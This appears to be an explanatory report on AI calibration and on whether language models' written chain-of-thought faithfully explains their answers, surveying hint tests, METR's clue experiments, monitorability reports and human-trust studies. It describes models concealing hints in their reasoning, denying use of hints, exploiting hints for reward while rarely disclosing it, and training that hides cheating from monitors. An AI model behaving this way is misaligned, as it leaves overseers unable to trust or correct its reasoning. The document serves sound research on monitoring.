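Even on familiar questions, good calibration on average can hide serious errors. Suppose a medical AI gives 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence, and is right about 846 of 900 adults and 54 of 100 babies. It is right 900 times in total, so its overall calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident about babies by 36 percentage points.

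Human forecasts show a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas.

Developers can check each group separately if they know which groups matter and have enough data. Measuring a success rate of about 90% to within three points takes nearly 400 answers. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether the patient is a baby, divide patients into 1,024 groups, so checking every group would take about 400,000 diagnoses with known outcomes.

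The choice of bins can hide errors too. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 62% confidence and gets 26 right, then gives 50 at 68% and gets 39 right. It is ten points too confident in the first set and ten points too doubtful in the second. If researchers put all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the measured calibration error is zero.

When disasters are rare, an error of a fraction of a percentage point can still matter a great deal. Suppose a guardrail gives each of a million actions a 0.01% chance of disaster, when the real chance is 0.1%. It would predict 100 disasters, but about 1,000 would happen. Its expected calibration error would be only 0.09 points, far smaller than that of any language model described above. On the log-odds scale used in the Scientist AI design, the error would be about 2.3, which is large and reflects the tenfold underestimate.

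### Questions that nobody can score

Some questions have answers that no one can check. If a government requires vaccination, researchers can count the deaths that follow but can't observe how many people would have died without the requirement. A forecaster's record on events that did happen is only indirect evidence of skill on such questions.

Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get better evidence using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure what that decision caused. This should show how much worse AI forecasters are at questions about causes than at ordinary ones, though the difference might not be the same in the real world, which is more complicated.

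When people supply the answers, a model may learn to predict what they believe rather than what is true, as in the example of the stolen diamond. When a guardrail blocks an action, there is also no way to see whether the action would have done harm, so the guardrail's record can show which approvals went wrong but not how many refusals were mistakes. Operators could find out by letting through a few rejected actions at random, but this would be reckless for the actions with the worst predicted consequences, whose estimates they most need to check.

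## Written reasoning as an explanation of the answer

When nobody can check whether an answer is right, people may have to judge it by the reasons behind it. Most leading language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers often treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

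### The hint test

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons for an answer, so they test its explanations by supplying a reason themselves. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint pointing to a different answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

Suppose the model is asked which of four drugs a patient with asthma should avoid. It picks D, propranolol, which can narrow the airways. The researchers then add to the question that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, paracetamol. The model now picks A and writes that some studies have linked paracetamol to asthma. That may be true, but the model chose D the first time, when it could have used the same studies. The professor's opinion changed the answer, and the explanation doesn't mention it.

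Suppose the researchers do this with 200 questions. The model switches to the hinted answer on 60 of them and mentions the hint in 15 of those cases, a disclosure rate of 25%. Some switches would have happened without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If the model switched to the two remaining options five times each, about five of the 60 switches probably happened by chance. Excluding those, the corrected rate is 15 out of 55, or 27%.

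According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They put biases into prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations didn't mention the biases. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this rules out the simplest account, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

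*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure a little and then stopped helping. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

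### Newer results

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and more explicit versions of the hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a weak predictor of the rate, and the kind of hint mattered more.

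| What the hint tells the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to first place, changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

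Models disclosed social pressure least often and hints that involved breaking rules most often. This is somewhat reassuring for people looking for misconduct, but less so for a doctor who tells a model their suspected diagnosis and then asks for an independent opinion.

Users who read only the final answers may also see less than the researchers did. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

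Anthropic reported that this test had stopped working on some newer Claude models because they no longer followed hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication at Redwood Research, found that all 30 models it tested still followed some hints. The models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes solved the question without help on a second attempt. When the researcher removed those questions, the gap fell to 19 points. A right hint may also lead a model to a good argument, which then looks like a sufficient reason for the answer by itself.

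The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often but rarely mentioned them. However, their developer shows outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so mentions of the hints may have been left out.

All these rates depend on the method used to judge whether an explanation discloses the hint. Young's two methods of classifying the same explanations gave 69.7% and 82.6%. Young also found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. The Redwood replication reproduced Anthropic's figure only by using an older model as the judge. The underlying difficulty, according to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), is that no definitive measure of faithfulness exists unless researchers already know how the model reasoned.

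Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked if one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked if it is shorter, with a different argument each time. The two answers can't both be right, so at least one of the arguments supports a wrong answer. Models trained to reason did better on this test but still failed sometimes.

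### Leaving something out

An explanation can omit a cause without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. In their experiments on small models, the test classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. But when they replaced the written reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer often changed (in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint). Where the answer changed, the reasoning had helped produce it, even though it didn't mention the hint.

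They also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. They infer that the model can disclose the hint but often omits it for brevity. Extra attempts barely increased disclosure when the hint was a mark beside the answer or an entry in the question's data, which suggests that those omissions have a different cause.

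This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't reassure users much. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the professor's influence, a 13% chance would be enough to produce at least one mention in 16 attempts about 90% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Someone who reads a single explanation would still miss that influence 87% of the time.

Models also omit influences on their answers when they explain them afterwards. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into a model's chain of thought reliably changed its answers, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned that text. Qwen3-235B disclosed only 17.9% of the most extreme insertions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models denied seeing a hint that they were using.

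### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next word. For a longer calculation, it can write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text contains some of the work. But a model can take in a hint such as "the professor says A" without writing anything, so the hint test may measure the kind of influence that written reasoning is least likely to show.

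METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers gave three models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues took several steps to work out, such as a software log that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The answers were whole numbers, so the models were unlikely to guess them.

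METR counted an explanation as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue, only three explanations plausibly failed this test. Under a stricter standard that required mentioning the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. For example, if a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7. That explanation misstates where the idea came from but still shows the reader the calculation.

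METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the reasoning without seeing the clues and judge whether the other model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues simple enough to use without writing out any reasoning. However, METR's prompt pushed models to use the clues nearly every time, which may have made them write about the clues more than they otherwise would.

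In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between easy and hard questions by reading models' activations. On easy factual questions, they could read the final answer from the activations long before the text revealed it, while the text still read as if the answer were undecided. Stopping at that point shortened the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, the saving was at most 30%, and more of the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer.

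Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that people can't always trust written reasoning, even when the model couldn't have answered without it. They gave models patient records, asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses, and kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model got the diagnosis right.

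If *p*₁ is the success rate with the fact and *p*₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

of the correct answers. For example, if the model is right in 50% of attempts when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. If the reasoning cites sex as a factor in only 1% of them, most of its influence goes unreported.

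For one small model, Qwen3-8B, the real figures were at least 19% for the patient's sex and at least 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. The model couldn't reach the answer without reasoning, so the reasoning wasn't made up to justify an answer it already had. When Bürger and colleagues added the two facts only after the model had reached a diagnosis, they had 7% and 14% of their full effect. Most of their influence therefore came earlier, and it seems to have been spread over many small choices.

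METR's clues required several steps of work, while a patient's sex can bias a diagnosis without needing a separate step. Bürger and colleagues suggest that written reasoning will reveal an influence if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps on it. If they are right, people could expect the written reasoning to reveal a complicated plan to deceive them, but not a slight bias in how a model weighs evidence. They tested only harmless tasks and models with up to 31 billion parameters, so we don't know how well this applies to the largest systems.

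### Training pressure on the text

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by rewarding or penalising what it contains. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning shows signs of cheating, training can remove the signs while the cheating continues. Rewarding disclosure can also fail, because a model could get a perfect score on Bürger and colleagues' measure by naming every fact in the record as important, which would give the doctor no useful information.

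Written reasoning also becomes less informative if models need it less. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models, and that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the company's evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that the company has seen no hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning was still readable.

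Outsiders can't easily verify such reports. Davies and Bearman recommend that companies publish five measures, including scores on several tests of faithfulness. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some but not all of them.

### Building the explanation into the system

Some designs try to avoid the problem by making the answer depend on the explanation. One kind of model first scores a list of concepts that people understand, then combines the scores with a simple formula. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, with the formula

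risk score = 0.6 × fluid + 0.3 × enlarged heart.

If the model scores fluid at 0.9 and an enlarged heart at 0.2, the risk score is 0.60. A doctor who sees no fluid can set the fluid score to zero, and the risk score falls to 0.06. The doctor knows exactly how the concepts led to the result, which no hint test can establish for written reasoning.

But a neural network still computes the concept scores from the image, and the formula doesn't explain how. The score for "fluid" might also reflect something else that helped in training, such as which hospital took the X-ray. Developers also have to choose the concepts in advance, which is practical for X-rays but much harder for an oracle that has to answer questions on any subject.

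In another approach, the model translates a question into a program, which ordinary software then runs. Young credits this method, called Faithful CoT, to Lyu and colleagues. If someone asks how many 250-millilitre cups they can fill from a three-litre jug, the model writes 3000 / 250 and the software returns 12. The program shows how the software actually calculated the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. Young also notes that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be turned into code.

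### Tracing the calculation

Researchers can also study the calculation directly by looking for patterns of activations that correspond to concepts, changing one, and checking whether the answer changes. If weakening the pattern for "professor" moves the answer from A back to D, the professor influenced the answer, whether or not the written reasoning mentions it.

Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words, to follow ideas related to a hint through the network. They also estimated how much of the hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. Researchers can test for this effect by giving the model the original question together with the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. If the model now chooses the hinted answer, the reasoning carried the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning could carry this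 influence without mentioning the hint. In the asthma example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to start with the studies on paracetamol, which might then lead it to answer A. The explanation would accurately describe how the studies led to the answer but would omit the professor's influence on where the model started.

The main advantage of tracing is that it doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. But its results also need interpretation, and researchers have to choose which influences to look for. Bürger and colleagues accept that people may disagree about which factors are the main ones.

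### Arguments with a probability for each step

The Scientist AI design would give every statement in an explanation a probability. Suppose it argues that a patient shouldn't take propranolol, in four steps:

1. The patient has asthma.
2. Propranolol will narrow this patient's airways.
3. The prescribed dose is high enough for the narrowing to be severe.
4. The patient's inhaler won't reverse it in time.

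If each step has a 90% probability given the steps before it, the probability that they are all true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or about 66%.

The calculation also shows what further checking is worth. If a test confirms that the patient has asthma, the total rises to about 73%.

The words "given the steps before it" are essential. If someone instead estimated each step separately at 90%, the probability that all four are true could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It would be 60% if no two steps could be false at once, and 90% if the steps could only be false together.

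The drug might also be dangerous for a reason outside the argument, so the result isn't the total probability that it is dangerous. If there is a 30% chance of danger when the argument fails, the total is 0.656 + 0.344 × 0.3 ≈ 76%. The result also depends on the probabilities assigned to the steps, which may be wrong. If the true probability of each step were 80%, the chance that all four are true would be 41%.

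Scoring the steps makes an argument easier to check for consistency, but it can't reveal what the argument leaves out, such as another drug the patient takes. Scoring also doesn't show that the argument produced the system's answer, since Scientist AI's Predictor can answer without the Explainer.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if people make better decisions with it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

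| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The full reasoning made people accept more right answers but didn't help them reject wrong ones. An argument for the answer made them accept more right and wrong answers. People judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

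People also rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, calling it helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the argument after the answer was given, so it couldn't have been a record of how the AI reached it. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong.

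In a larger experiment, explanations didn't improve accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, but a further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

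*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also cites research in which explanations did help, by showing people where the model's reasoning differed from their own.

Explanations seem to work better when people can compare them with evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Giving them the relevant passages or an AI explanation made them faster without making them less accurate overall. But on answers that combined information from several places, people who had the AI's explanation relied more on the AI and were somewhat less accurate than with the document alone. In a claim-checking study by Sun, participants reported using the explanations for 55.5% of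 claims when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. One said that reading them sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic. Explanations can therefore help people who use them to decide what to check.

### Explanations from a system that knows more than its reader

The engineering problems were at least within human ability. With a superhuman system, even experts often couldn't fall back on solving the problem themselves.

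Palod and colleagues' results give a small hint of how well experts might judge a superhuman system's answers. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 58.9% with the full reasoning and 56.7% with arguments for and against. The reasoning probably helped even though they couldn't have produced it, but 58.9% is only about 9 points better than guessing. The gap in ability between these readers and the AI was also much smaller than the gap between an expert and a superhuman system would be.

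A reader doesn't always have to understand a whole argument to check it. Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean to check every step, but people could check some steps themselves. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a reader who checks 50 at random has only a 5% chance of finding the error. A second AI that looked for flaws could tell the reader which step to check. This works only if the second AI finds the flaw and reports it, and if the reader can recognise it.

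The explanation also has to use ideas the reader understands. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring whether people can follow a model's reasoning and whether the text includes the steps they need. The scores are a lower bound on monitorability, since a more capable AI might understand reasoning that people can't. They don't measure faithfulness, so an explanation that is easy to follow could still be a simplified story about a calculation that has no human equivalent.

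People can test some claims about a system's reasons without understanding the subject. For thyroid diagnoses, Bürger and colleagues removed the patient's sex from the input and counted how often the answers changed. They didn't need to know how sex affects the diagnosis. Similarly, if a superhuman system's explanation for rejecting a bridge design was one particular joint, engineers could change that joint in the plans and ask again. If the answer stayed the same, they would have reason to doubt the explanation.

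Such tests take a lot of computing, and someone has to choose what to change. Bürger and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to study fairly small models. A thyroid record has 22 facts, which form 231 pairs and more than four million possible combinations. A superhuman system's answer might depend on thousands of facts, including some that nobody thought to question. Engineers could use the tests to reject some explanations, but an explanation that passed might still leave out the most important reason.
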